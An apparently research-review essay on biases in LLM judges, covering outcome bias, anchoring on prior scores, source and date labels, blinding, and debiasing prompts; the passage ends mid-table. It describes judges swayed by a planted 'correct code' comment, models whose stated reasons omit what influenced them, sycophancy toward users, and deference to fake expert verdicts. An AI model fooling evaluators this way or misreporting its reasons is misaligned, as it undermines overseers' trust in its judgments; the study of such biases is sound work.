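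Some judges are too strict. In *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026), GPT-5.4 mini agreed with the test results for 94.1% of failing functions but only 52.2% of passing ones. Since it rejected nearly half of the working code, it would benefit most from learning that a function had passed. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) also reports that judges underrated code written by people. Failure to notice faulty behaviour was the most common cause of wrongful acceptances, at 37%, and misreading a statement in the code caused 19% of wrongful rejections.

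These rates may not apply to today's strongest models. Shahriar and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox. A developer should measure both error rates for a given judge before deciding how large its score gap should be.

### Comments that vouch for the code

In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) changed the appearance of programs without changing their behavior. They used 200 programming problems in each of five languages, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. The changes included adding a comment, renaming variables and inserting unused functions.

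The two-word comment "correct code" had the largest effect. It raised Llama 3.1 70B's acceptance of correct Python programs from 49% to 83%, but also raised its acceptance of incorrect ones from 17% to 42%. GPT-4o's acceptance of incorrect programs rose from 37% to 49%. A comment that misdescribed the task lowered GPT-4o's acceptance of correct Java programs from 86.5% to 59.8%. Having the judge write test cases first helped only modestly.

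None of these cues is strong enough evidence of correctness to justify such shifts. A careless author is about as likely as a careful one to type "correct code" above a program. A misleading comment might hint that the author misunderstood the task, but the judge can read the program itself. Replacing the variable names with 24 random letters makes code harder to follow, yet in 80% of cases it made judges more inclined to accept the program.

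Judges that choose between two pieces of code have similar problems. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) found that irrelevant text in the prompt reduced a GPT-based judge's accuracy in choosing between unit tests (small programs that check other code) from 77.5% to 62.5%.

### An earlier score on the page

For writing, the closest equivalent to a reported failure is a low mark from a previous judge. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 tasks, five each in summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. GPT-5.2 produced one competent answer to each task. Eight models then scored the answers from 0 to 5, with 4 as the threshold for acceptance.

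Each answer appeared in three versions. One had no extra information, one described the answer as a revision, and one also gave an attempt number and a "prior score". The researchers drew the prior score at random between 0 and 3.99, so it always signalled an earlier rejection. They made 100 calls for each combination of model, task, version and temperature. Of the 192,000 attempted evaluations, 185,271 gave a usable score.

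| Model | Change in score with a prior score | Change in acceptance (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The fall in score was statistically significant for every model except Llama 3.1 8B, though it was tiny for Llama 3.3 70B. Scores for code review fell by only 0.05 on average, compared with 0.28 to 0.34 for the other kinds of task. There were only five texts of each kind, so that difference is weak evidence about code review in general.

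No answer came with a high prior score, so the figures are not score gaps. They also include the effects of giving an attempt number and calling the answer a revision. For one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1's average score was 5.00 without extra information, 4.80 when the prompt called the piece a revision, and 4.36 when the prompt also gave an attempt number and a low prior score.

The prompt presented the prior scores as genuine, but they were for an earlier draft, so they were only weak evidence about the current one. A small reduction would be reasonable. But for this piece, GPT-4.1 reacted almost equally to prior scores of 1.0 and 3.9, which looks less like reasoning because 1.0 is a much worse score. On a summarisation task, by contrast, each extra point in the prior score raised GPT-4.1's own score by about 0.27.

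Kapetanovic and colleagues also used 441 real cases from a system that checks whether companies' messaging campaigns follow the rules. People had sorted each case into one of three categories, and an older model had sorted 222 of them wrongly. GPT-4.1 sorted 21.6% of those 222 correctly when working alone, but only 11.3% when it saw the older model's answer. For the other 219 cases, the researchers deliberately showed GPT-4.1 a wrong answer, and its accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%.

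GPT-4.1 had little reason to overrule the older model, even though this looks like a clear case of harmful influence. Over all 441 cases, the older model was right 49.7% of the time, and GPT-4.1 working alone was right about 48.8% of the time. Still, the developer gains nothing from a second judge that defers to the first.

### How much a grade reveals about an essay

Essay marks are often poor evidence of quality. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) compared models' marks with human marks on 55 physics essays. The models' rankings correlated at only about 0.1 with the combined human ranking, and the human markers agreed with one another even less, with an average correlation of 0.05. A previous mark from one of these people would be almost no evidence of an essay's quality, so it should hardly affect a judge's mark.

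Even a good marker's score can mislead a judge that doesn't know how strict the marker is. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that two models whose scores correlated equally well with human scores could differ by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. A previous score of 600 might therefore be high for one marker and low for another. The study also found that when a model scores several qualities in a single call, its general impression affects all the scores. If a reported rejection worsened that impression, it could lower the grammar score too.

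The same problem arises with research papers. *Justice in Judgment* (2025) found that AI reviewers gave higher ratings to authors from prestigious institutions and were also swayed by seniority and publication history. A publication history records the past outcomes of an author's other papers. It may help predict the quality of an unread paper, but a reviewer who can read the paper should need it much less.

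A better test could use the design of *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), in which six AI reviewers complete a conference review form for papers that differ only in a statement about the authors' use of AI. Replacing that statement with "accepted at last year's conference" or "rejected from last year's conference" would measure the score gap directly.

### Labels of source and date

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose the better of two texts and give a short reason. The texts were 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. Each text came with an invented label, such as "written recently (in 2025)" or "written a long time ago (in 1950)", and the researchers then swapped the labels.

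GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was labelled 2025 and the other was labelled 1950, but 42% of the time when the labels were swapped. The table gives this difference, in percentage points, for each pair of labels. A positive number means the model favoured the label named first.

| Labels | GPT-4o, answers | GPT-4o, stories | Gemini, answers | Gemini, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
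| 2025 or 1950 | 30 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Human or unknown source | 7 | 14 | 3 | 6 |
| Human or language model | 4 | 16 | 6 | 22 |

With 100 pairs in each test, a difference of 3 or 4 points could easily be chance, though larger ones are less likely to be. GPT-4o also favoured answers attributed to an "expert" over those from an unknown source by 18 points.

Part of the shifts for factual answers may be reasonable, since an answer from 1950 is more likely to be out of date and an expert is more likely to be right about something the judge can't verify. The shifts for stories are a bias, because the judge can learn almost nothing about a story's quality from its date or author that it can't see by reading the story. A human author also mattered more for stories than for factual answers, which is the opposite of what should have happened if the models had been using the labels sensibly.

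### Reasons that leave out the label

In all these tests, the label never appeared in either model's stated reasons, which were qualities such as clarity and completeness. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with six models and more kinds of label, and again found that the labels rarely or never appeared in most models' reasons. Claude 3 Haiku's choices between stories shifted by 71 points with the date labels, but its reasons never referred to a date.

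Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 235B were exceptions. When judging factual answers, they mentioned the date in 46% and 57% of their reasons, respectively, but their choices still shifted by 37 and 32 points. Mentioning a label therefore does not stop it from having an effect, although a model that gives newer information as its reason for preferring a factual answer may be using the date sensibly. Ye and colleagues found that judges also gave citations as a reason for preferring an answer, even when the citations were fake.

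The test design partly explains why the model's reasons don't mention the label. The prompt in *The Silent Judge* requires the model to state its choice before its reason, so the written reason can't have influenced the choice. The model must also explain why the chosen response is better, which invites comments about the text. And an explanation shouldn't mention a label that made no difference to that particular choice. But GPT-4o's choices between factual answers shifted by 30 points with the date, so faithful explanations would have mentioned the date at least some of the time.

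This matters for any remedy that relies on a judge's account of its own reasons. Suppose a developer tells a judge to reread its explanation and change the score if the outcome influenced it. The explanation covers only clarity and completeness, so the judge finds nothing to correct. Asking the judge directly whether the outcome mattered may work no better, since some of Baron and Hershey's students wrongly said it hadn't mattered.

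A counterfactual-generation prompt has the advantage of not requiring the judge to admit anything. But a judge could write a convincing paragraph about how the patient might have survived and still give the same low score. The paragraph would show that the judge followed the instruction, but not that the alternatives affected its verdict.

Passing the written reasons to a second model that isn't shown the outcome doesn't solve the problem either, because the first model selected which strengths and weaknesses to mention after it was shown the outcome. If a failure leads the first model to list more weaknesses, as bad endings led the Dutch supervisors to do, the second model will give a lower score even though it wasn't shown the failure.

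## Telling a model to ignore what it knows, and withholding it instead

A developer can send a second model the original case with the result removed, instead of passing on a judge's written reasons. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) compared this kind of blinding with instructions to ignore a fact. The facts were a person's race and gender, or which party to a dispute was the user. The experiments didn't test withholding outcomes, but the method would work for them too.

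### Distance from the blinded answer

The first experiment uses 65 short cases in which someone must make a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, and yes is always the favourable answer. Each case has eight versions, describing the person as male or female and as Asian, Black, Hispanic or white, for a total of 520 prompts. A ninth version leaves out race and gender and calls the person "they". A model's answer to this version is its blinded answer, which serves the same purpose as a foresight condition.

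Christian and Mazor measured how strongly a model leaned towards yes, using the probabilities it assigned to the two words:

Response = ln(probability of yes ÷ probability of no)

Responses and distances are in logits. A response of 0 means that yes and no are equally likely, 1.34 means a 79% chance of yes, and 3.85 means 98%. The distance is the absolute difference between the response with race and gender stated and the blinded response to the same case, averaged over all the prompts.

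The average distance does not show how many decisions changed, because a large distance does not always mean a different decision. Moving from 0 to 3.85 raises the chance of yes from 50% to about 98%, but moving from 8 to 11.85 raises it only from 99.97% to 99.999%.

### What the instructions did

The two models were GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Both are now well behind the best judges. The table gives their average distance from the blinded answer, in logits.

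| Instruction | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| Do not discriminate | 4.85 | 2.48 |
| Ignore race and gender | 4.64 | 2.49 |
| Answer as if you did not know them | 9.24 | 5.46 |
| Rewrite the case without them, then answer | 7.25 | 3.81 |

Every instruction moved both models further from the answer they gave when the information was withheld. In the last condition, the user asked for a version of the case without race or gender, and the researchers inserted a correct rewrite as if the model had produced it. The user then told the model to consider only the rewrite and imagine it had never seen the original. Even then, GPT-4.1 was nearly twice as far from that answer as it was with no instruction, and Qwen was nearly three times as far.

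### Why the groups could look more equal

The instructions did reduce the average differences between groups. Both models still favoured Black people after each of the first three instructions, and Qwen still favoured women after two of them. After the rewrite, neither race nor gender had a significant effect.

This is compatible with a growing distance because a group difference compares one group with another, while the distance compares each answer with the blinded one. Suppose the blinded response to a loan application is 0:

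| Prompt | Response for a man | Response for a woman | Difference | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Ignore gender | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

In this invented example, the instruction removed the discrimination and made the model approve nearly everyone. Both real models showed a milder version of this, leaning further towards yes than their blinded copies when told to ignore race and gender. After the rewrite, GPT-4.1 leaned too far towards yes and Qwen too far towards no.

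Averages can also hide biases that cancel out across cases. In a scholarship case, GPT-4.1 favoured male applicants by 0.67 logits without an instruction, but favoured female applicants by 1.95 logits when asked what it would have decided without knowing the applicant's gender.

Some of the extra distance may come from the wording of the instructions rather than from race or gender. Christian and Mazor appear to have used the same 65 blinded answers throughout, all replies to the plain question. Asking "What would your decision have been if you didn't know?" might produce more yeses even for a case that never mentioned race or gender. Running each instruction on the blinded cases as well would separate the effect of the wording from the effect of race and gender. The models also had to answer in one word, so the results may not apply to a judge that reasons before answering.

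### Asking a fresh copy

Christian and Mazor then gave each model a tool for sending a prompt to a new copy of itself, which would see nothing else from the conversation. They described what the tool did but left the models to decide when to use it. The models rarely did so unless the prompt asked them to disregard something:

| Instruction | GPT-4.1 used the tool | Qwen2.5-7B used the tool |
|---|---|---|
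| None | 3% | 0% |
| Do not discriminate | 0% | 1% |
| Ignore race and gender | 24% | 30% |
| Answer as if you did not know them | 35% | 8% |

The prompts the models wrote for their copies were often flawed. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender outright, but after being told to ignore them, it left gendered pronouns in 33% of its calls. Qwen left them in 78%. Sometimes a model left out the question, as if the copy had already read the conversation.

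To find out what a model would do with a properly blinded answer, the researchers wrote the redacted prompts themselves. They showed each model its copy's yes or no and calculated the probability of a final yes:

P(yes) = P(copy says yes) × P(yes after a yes) + P(copy says no) × P(yes after a no)

Suppose the copy answers yes 70% of the time, and the informed model answers yes 95% of the time when the copy answers yes and 10% of the time when it answers no. The final probability of a yes is 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.695, almost the same as the copy's 0.70. The real models also mostly followed their copies' answers. With each of the three instructions, the distance was smaller than with no instruction, and no group had a significant advantage.

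The setup partly guarantees this success, since the informed model only has to repeat the answer it receives. A developer who already has a properly redacted case could use the copy's verdict and skip the informed model. Using both is useful when the informed model must work out what to remove, or when the developer wants to know whether it will override the copy's verdict.

### Overruling the copy

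The second experiment used 60 disputes, such as one between roommates about cleaning, to test sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user. Each prompt gave both parties' accounts in full and labelled one as the user's. Switching the label moved GPT-4.1 an average of 9.34 logits towards the user's side, and Qwen 16.10. No instruction brought Qwen's shift below 11 logits. Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic made it overcorrect, with a bias of 5.94 logits against the user.

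The blinded copies read the same accounts labelled with random letters. GPT-4.1 followed its copy's verdict 83% of the time when the verdict favoured the user and 76% when it did not. For Qwen, the figures were 94% and 89%. (The paper also gives Qwen an overall rate of 85%, which is inconsistent with those two figures.) Consulting the copy reduced sycophancy much more than the instructions did, but a significant bias remained.

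Christian and Mazor conclude that both models were sometimes "knowingly sycophantic". The uneven overrides show that the user's identity still influenced the models after they had seen a neutral verdict. But the same bias that distorted the original answer could have distorted the final one, without any intention to flatter.

The same procedure would expose outcome bias without settling that question. Suppose a blinded copy gives a physician's decision 8 out of 10, and the informed judge reads that score, learns that the patient died and gives a 5. If the judge repeatedly lowers the score after deaths but not after recoveries, a reader can see from the log that the outcome influenced it, even if its written reasons never mention the outcome.

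### Outcomes learned in training

A fresh copy cannot help if the outcome is in the model's training data. A judge grading a decision that led to a famous bankruptcy may know about the bankruptcy even if the prompt leaves it out. *ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could answer as if it were an earlier date, a task the paper compares to research on hindsight bias. It uses the term "leakage" for any use of later information. Two of its tasks first check that the model knows the later fact, because otherwise the model could not leak it.

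In the first of these tasks, models predict a share price a year after the cutoff date, and a prediction within 3% of the real price counts as leaked. GPT-4o leaked 87% of the time when told only the date, but 7% when also told not to use later information. However, the average gap between its predictions and those of professional analysts grew from $72 to $491. It seems to have avoided the price it remembered without making a sensible forecast. Gemini 1.5 Pro did better. Its leakage fell from 36% to 6%, and its gap from the analysts grew only from $78 to $85.

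The other task asks for the exact date of an unpredictable event, such as a disaster, and the only valid response is to decline. When told not to use information from after a cutoff date, GPT-4o still gave the right date 38% of the time if the cutoff was a week before the event, but only 3.5% if it was a year before. For Gemini, the figures were 98% and 72%. These rates may exaggerate the problem, because asking when a ship ran aground presupposes that it did, and a model could easily treat this as an ordinary history question.

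Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, avoid that difficulty by asking for probabilities. They gave nine models questions from forecasting tournaments and told them to use only knowledge from before 2023. Some questions had been settled before the models' training data ended, and others only afterwards. The models forecast the first group much better, and the instruction removed only 48% of that advantage. Human forecasters found the two groups about equally hard, so question difficulty is unlikely to explain the rest.

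Li and colleagues found no reference to later events in 98.8% of the written reasoning they checked from the three models specially trained to reason. Yet these models kept a larger advantage on the older questions than the other six did.

Other studies have produced conflicting results on whether reasoning helps. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) includes questions such as when the Tokyo Olympics would take place, to be answered as if it were 2018. The right answer is 2020, because nobody knew then that a pandemic would delay the Games. Three models without special reasoning training answered an average of 19% of such questions correctly, compared with 82.5% when asked directly about facts that had changed. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, got about 70% of the Olympics-style questions right.

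By contrast, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* that asking GPT-4o to think step by step lowered its success on questions of this kind from 51% to 25%. Asking it to restate its cutoff in one short sentence raised its success to 65%. Before grading, a judge told to ignore what it knows could likewise state what the decision maker knew, which would take little extra computation.

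Knowing an outcome does not necessarily have a large effect on a judgment. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) had language models read statements by the US central bank and used the models' readings in forecasts of economic growth. They compared modern models with models trained only on text written before each document. Most of the modern models had memorized which years had strong growth, but the researchers detected no resulting improvement in the forecasts. A smaller effect is possible, because their test could not reliably detect differences in forecasting error below roughly 9% to 13%.

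### Training a model to respect a date

Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, trained smaller models to recognise leakage. A stronger model, GPT-5.4, read a question, a cutoff date and a possible answer, then explained whether the answer used information from after that date. The smaller models learned to write these critiques, but in the test they answered the questions without writing a critique first.

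| Model | Leakage on event dates | Leakage in Wikipedia-style facts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 76.8% | 21.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after training | 0.8% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.3% | 13.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.5% | 16.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.0% | 15.8% |

The fall to 0.8% is less impressive than it looks, since a model can score perfectly on event dates by always declining to answer. The Wikipedia task is more informative because the model has to state facts that were already known at the cutoff. On that task, leakage fell by about a third and accuracy rose from 61.7% to 66.2%. Neither task involves grading, so these results don't show whether this training would make a judge fairer.

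Ding and colleagues also found that "Use only information available before May 1, 2009" worked better than "Assume today is May 1, 2009", and that putting the cutoff before the question worked better than putting it after.

The surest way to withhold an outcome from a model is to train it only on text written before it happened. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes twelve models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, each round of training taking about 2,000 hours of processor time. Each model has 1.3 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, so they are unlikely to judge difficult decisions well. Misdated text can also let later facts into the training data. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) mentions a 13-billion-parameter model trained on historical text that still learned later facts.

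It is usually easier to choose cases whose outcomes are not in the model's training data, such as private cases or those decided after the data ends. For a public case, a developer can give the model the file without its ending and ask what happened next. If the model describes the real outcome in detail, leaving the ending out of the prompt will not withhold the outcome from it.

### What carries over to outcomes

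The distance measure would work well for outcomes because it would show when a judge has no score gap but is still far from its foresight score.

The failure of the ignore instructions may not extend to current judges. People often fail to ignore what they know, but the newer models in Jhang's experiment showed no hindsight bias on average when given an ignore instruction. Those models were estimating probabilities, so nobody yet knows which result better predicts how a current judge would grade a decision with a known outcome.

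Removing an outcome from a file can also be harder than replacing "she" with "they". *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific tasks, tried to hide from judges which model had done the work. It removed model names from folders and text and withheld the cost data, which could have identified the company, but writing style could still reveal the model. In a medical file, a reference to an inquiry could reveal a bad outcome, and so could details that the writer chose in hindsight.

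Blinding will not always be worth the trouble. In *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026), hiding the experimental condition from a judge lowered its scores by only 0.8 percentage points. A developer can test a sample of cases with and without the outcome before redacting thousands of files.

### When blinding costs too much

Race and gender should have no bearing on the decisions in Christian and Mazor's cases, so the right target is the answer the model gives without that information. But if an outcome is informative about what is being judged, withholding it removes real evidence.

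Two studies show how much less accurate judges can be without such evidence. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) asked judges to rate answers known to be correct. The judges gave high ratings to 97.5% of these answers when they could see the correct answer, but to only 73.3% when they could not.

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, had three judges check claims with and without the source text. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty claims a judge flags and the share of sound claims it does not flag, so guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored 0.775 to 0.795 with the source and 0.565 to 0.587 without it. Using a judge that cost 10 to 17 times as much did not make up for the missing source.

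Feedback from a poorly informed judge can also make work worse. When a model revised its answers using comments from a judge that could not see the task, the share of requirements it met fell from 84% to 70%. Simply telling the model to revise raised the share to 87%.

A failed test helps a judge of code in the same way as an answer key or a source text, although only the test result is an outcome. Suppose the judge from the earlier example, which approves 96% of correct programs and 75% of incorrect ones, reviews 100 programs, 80 of them correct. Without test results, it approves about 77 correct programs and 15 broken ones, so 16% of the approved programs don't work. Suppose the developer then rejects any program that fails a test, and the test fails 2% of correct programs and 90% of incorrect ones. If the test's mistakes are unrelated to the judge's, about 75 correct programs and 1.5 broken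 ones remain, and the share that don't work falls to 2%. Hiding the test results would protect the judge from outcome bias, but ten times as many broken programs would be approved.

A developer who wants a model to grade both the programmer's choices and the finished code can request the grades in separate calls. The prompt for grading the choices includes the specification and the choices but no test results. The other prompt includes everything, and the model judges whether the code works.

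This separation is harder when results and decisions alternate. An AI agent that repairs software might run a command, read the error message and use it to choose the next command. A judge cannot assess the second choice without the result of the first. The developer can cut the record just before the result of the choice being graded, but this requires a separate call to the judge for every choice. If the judge has to grade the whole record at once, it must see the outcomes, and only a prompt or further training can reduce their influence.

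## Prompts that make a model generate alternatives

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of counterfactual generation on judge models that know how a decision turned out. The same seems true of considering the opposite, the premortem and analysis of competing hypotheses. The studies below are therefore indirect evidence. Some prompt models for alternatives in tasks that involve no grading, and others test different prompts on judges with other biases.

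Similar names can make some studies look like more direct evidence than they are. In *LLMs on Trial* (2025), which tests models on court cases, "counterfactual prompting" means that the researchers change a fact of the case and send each version as a separate query. Like swapping the ending, this can detect a bias, but it doesn't require the model to generate an alternative. Neither does the five-number format in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*.

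### Guessing a hidden rule

The clearest evidence that considering the opposite can help a model comes from a number game that Peter Wason used in a 1960 experiment on people. He told them that 2-4-6 fit a hidden rule, and they proposed other triples to find the rule. Someone who suspects "even numbers rising by two" will often test 8-10-12, which fits. But the rule was any three increasing numbers, and only a triple that breaks the guess, such as 1-2-3, can show that the guess is too narrow.

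In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models a version of this game with up to 45 turns and various rules. They tested two instructions that had helped people. "Think-in-Opposites" tells the model to pick a property of its last triple and build a new triple with the opposite property. "Dual-Goal" tells it to look for both the hidden rule and its complement at once.

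The paper reports that these instructions raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. Those figures match the six models that reasoned before answering. Averaging the paper's results separately for the five that answered directly gives a much less impressive picture:

| Models | No added instruction | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six that reasoned first | 42% | 55% | 57% |
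| Five that answered directly | 19% | 25% | 13% |

The reasoning models' gains don't seem to come only from writing more. With reasoning on, Qwen3-14B wrote almost the same amount per turn with Dual-Goal as without it, but its success rate rose from 34% to 58%. Reasoning alone also raised success in the three Qwen3 models, but it lowered the ratio of triples that contradicted their guesses to triples that fitted them.

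Jhaveri and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on its own Think-in-Opposites answers, then gave it competition mathematics problems with up to five retries after a wrong answer. The trained model solved 60% of the problems in one set, compared with 33% for the untrained model. A larger model improved less, and its gain was not statistically significant.

In the number game, every proposed triple gets a yes or a no, so a poor guess wastes only a turn. Judging is harder in this respect, because a model that generates an alternative in which the patient survives gets no feedback and has to determine how much weight to give that possibility.

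### Forecasts and plans

Forecasting can show whether considering alternatives improves a model's probabilities, although it involves no known outcome that could distort the answer. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025), Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues tested 37 additions to a plain prompt on four models from 2024, using 100 yes-or-no questions about events later that year. They scored each forecast by the squared difference between the probability and the result (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better. The models' average scores ranged from 0.208 to 0.227.

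| Addition to the prompt | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Reason step by step | −0.011 |
| Pros and cons | −0.009 |
| Premortem | −0.008 |
| Counterfactual reasoning | −0.004 |
| Warning about overconfidence | 0.000 |
| Warning about anchoring | +0.001 |
| Propose, evaluate and select | +0.033 |

Only the last of these differences was statistically significant, and in that case the forecasts got worse. The premortem figure's margin of error is about ±0.011, so a small benefit is possible, but there is no sign that imagining failure helped more than ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Premortems make people more cautious, but this one did not make the models more cautious. Their forecasts averaged 15.4 percentage points from 50% with the premortem and 13.4 with the plain prompt.

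Imagining failure has helped models more when they are writing plans or answers. *SIMMER* (2026), a benchmark of planning tasks, reports that a "counterfactual foresight" prompt, which adds structured checks before the model writes its plan, reduced GPT-5.4's failures by an average of 1.48 per plan over 100 tasks. In *InvThink*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) had models list the possible harms of an answer and work through the consequences before writing it. The resulting answers were up to 32% less harmful than those written without this step, and up to 16% less harmful than those written with an existing safety prompt.

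A planner can fix a weakness in a plan, but a judge can't change the decision it is evaluating. The two-sided premortem in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) suits judging better. In this prompt, the forecaster has to suppose that the consensus was badly wrong and explain first why it was too high, then why it was too low. A judge could use a version of this whichever way the decision turned out.

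*Before the Action* (2026), a benchmark on generating hypotheses, includes analysis of competing hypotheses and a "what-if analysis" that assumes an alternative outcome and works backwards to its causes. The what-if analysis is the reversed premortem a judge would need, but the benchmark uses it to find hypotheses, not to grade decisions.

A prompt can also supply the alternatives itself, as in the tests that put both endings side by side. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) had ChatGPT agents accept or reject six gambles together instead of one at a time. A bias that the agents had picked up from human behaviour then appeared only where the possible gain equalled the possible loss.

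### Writing down a view before the complaint

Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, draws on Baron and Hershey's work and on Fischhoff's, with a user's complaint in place of the outcome. A complaint, like a bad outcome, can make it harder to recall how good the work looked beforehand. The method works as follows:

1. Before reading the user's reply, the model privately lists its main claims about the work, the evidence for each, and its confidence in each from 0 to 1.
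2. It reads the reply and works out which claims the reply concerns.
3. If its confidence in a claim was at least 0.5 and the complaint is vague, it keeps the work and asks which case failed. If the complaint is specific, it checks.
4. If its confidence was below 0.5, it asks a question or fixes the problem.

Bui tested five Gemini models, from 3.5 Flash-Lite to 4.0 Argon. In one test, the models reviewed code and then received a complaint that named no failing case. They reversed 12.2% of their correct judgments that the code met a requirement without the method, and one in 6,130 with it. The rule partly guarantees this result because it tells a confident model to keep its judgment when a complaint is vague.

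A test with reports and calculations is more informative because some of the complaints were right. Across the five models, a user wrongly criticised sound work in 75 trials and correctly criticised flawed work in 25.

| Method | Sound work spoiled | Flawed work fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 41 of 75 | 24 of 25 |
| Claims recorded after the complaint | 34 of 75 | 24 of 25 |
| Claims recorded before the complaint | 9 of 75 | 23 of 25 |

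The method made models much less responsive to worthless feedback and hardly less responsive to useful feedback, which is the effect a debiasing prompt should have on how models use outcomes. However, the trials all came from 20 scenarios, and 25 trials are too few to rule out some loss of responsiveness to useful feedback. The strongest model, 4.0 Argon, did not benefit here. It spoiled no sound work without the method and one piece in 15 with it. In another experiment, telling models to be stubborn made them resist mistaken hints, but it also made them reject valid ones more often.

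Thinking-in-Bets is a form of estimating before disclosure, which was the weakest remedy for people reading about the flooded farm. Its rule for using the record probably explains much of why it worked better. In the code reviews, showing a model only its earlier claims or only the rule failed. The flood readers had an earlier estimate but no instructions for using it, and the four models that took the same test in 2023 had no such instructions either. A judge could record a score before reading the ending, then change it only if the ending revealed a fact about the decision that the file had left out.

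The timing result is less encouraging for counterfactual generation. When the model wrote the same record after the complaint instead of before it, the share of work that passed review improved by less than a quarter as much. Bui's explanation is that by then the model writes a record that agrees with the critic. A counterfactual-generation prompt also comes after the judge has read the ending, so the alternatives could be skewed to fit that ending. Having to describe something that did not happen might reduce this problem, but Bui did not ask for alternatives and so did not test this.

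### Warnings and second looks

A counterfactual-generation prompt may change a judge's verdict in three ways. It makes the judge reason for longer, it hints that somebody is checking for a bias, and it gives the judge alternatives to consider. Only the last is specific to counterfactual generation. Studies of judges with other biases help show how much the first two can change verdicts on their own.

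In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared a warning with a self-review. The warning names a bias before the judge chooses between answers. In the self-review, the judge chooses first, then examines its choice for the named bias and reconsiders. They tested three judges on seven biases, including a preference for answers with invented citations and a preference for longer answers. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for those two biases.

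| Judge | Bias | Plain prompt | Warning | Self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Citations | 78.8 | 90.6 | 84.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Citations | 71.2 | 82.8 | 82.4 |
| Gemma 4 26B | Citations | 51.0 | 74.8 | 65.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Length | 94.0 | 95.2 | 98.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Length | 95.0 | 94.4 | 95.8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | Length | 76.4 | 75.4 | 91.6 |

Self-review improved 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias, while the warning improved 13 and made seven slightly worse. But the warning did better on invented citations, where Claude originally got 106 items wrong. The warning corrected 62 of these and self-review only 28. When self-review failed, Claude had typically recognised that the citation was fake but still declared its own choice unbiased.

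Yin and colleagues also tried a self-review that mentioned only "any systematic bias". They call it nearly as effective as naming the specific bias, and for two of the biases it was. But for length, it raised Claude's accuracy only from 94.0% to 94.8%, compared with 98.6% when the review named the bias. For citations, it achieved about a third of the gain from naming the bias. So part of the benefit came from telling the judge what to look for. The study didn't test a second review that left out bias altogether, so it can't show how much came from simply answering twice.

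A larger problem with the test is that the citations were always in the wrong answer, so a judge that distrusted every citation would have scored perfectly. Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025) show how to check for this in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*. They trained one bias detector on written analyses and another on yes-or-no labels alone, then rebuilt the length test so that the longer answer was always right. The label-only detector scored zero, while the one trained on analyses still performed well. A prompt meant to reduce outcome bias needs a similar check, using cases where the outcome really is evidence.

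*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this standard. Its judges could run code and inspect files to check whether an AI agent had finished a task. The prompt also claimed that a domain expert had already reviewed the work, and it gave the expert's verdict as the opposite of the one the judge had reached alone. The expert was therefore right only when the judge had been wrong. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its verdict to match the expert's, with no remedy and with each of four remedies.

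| Remedy | Right verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| Instruction not to defer to earlier verdicts | 5% | 12% |
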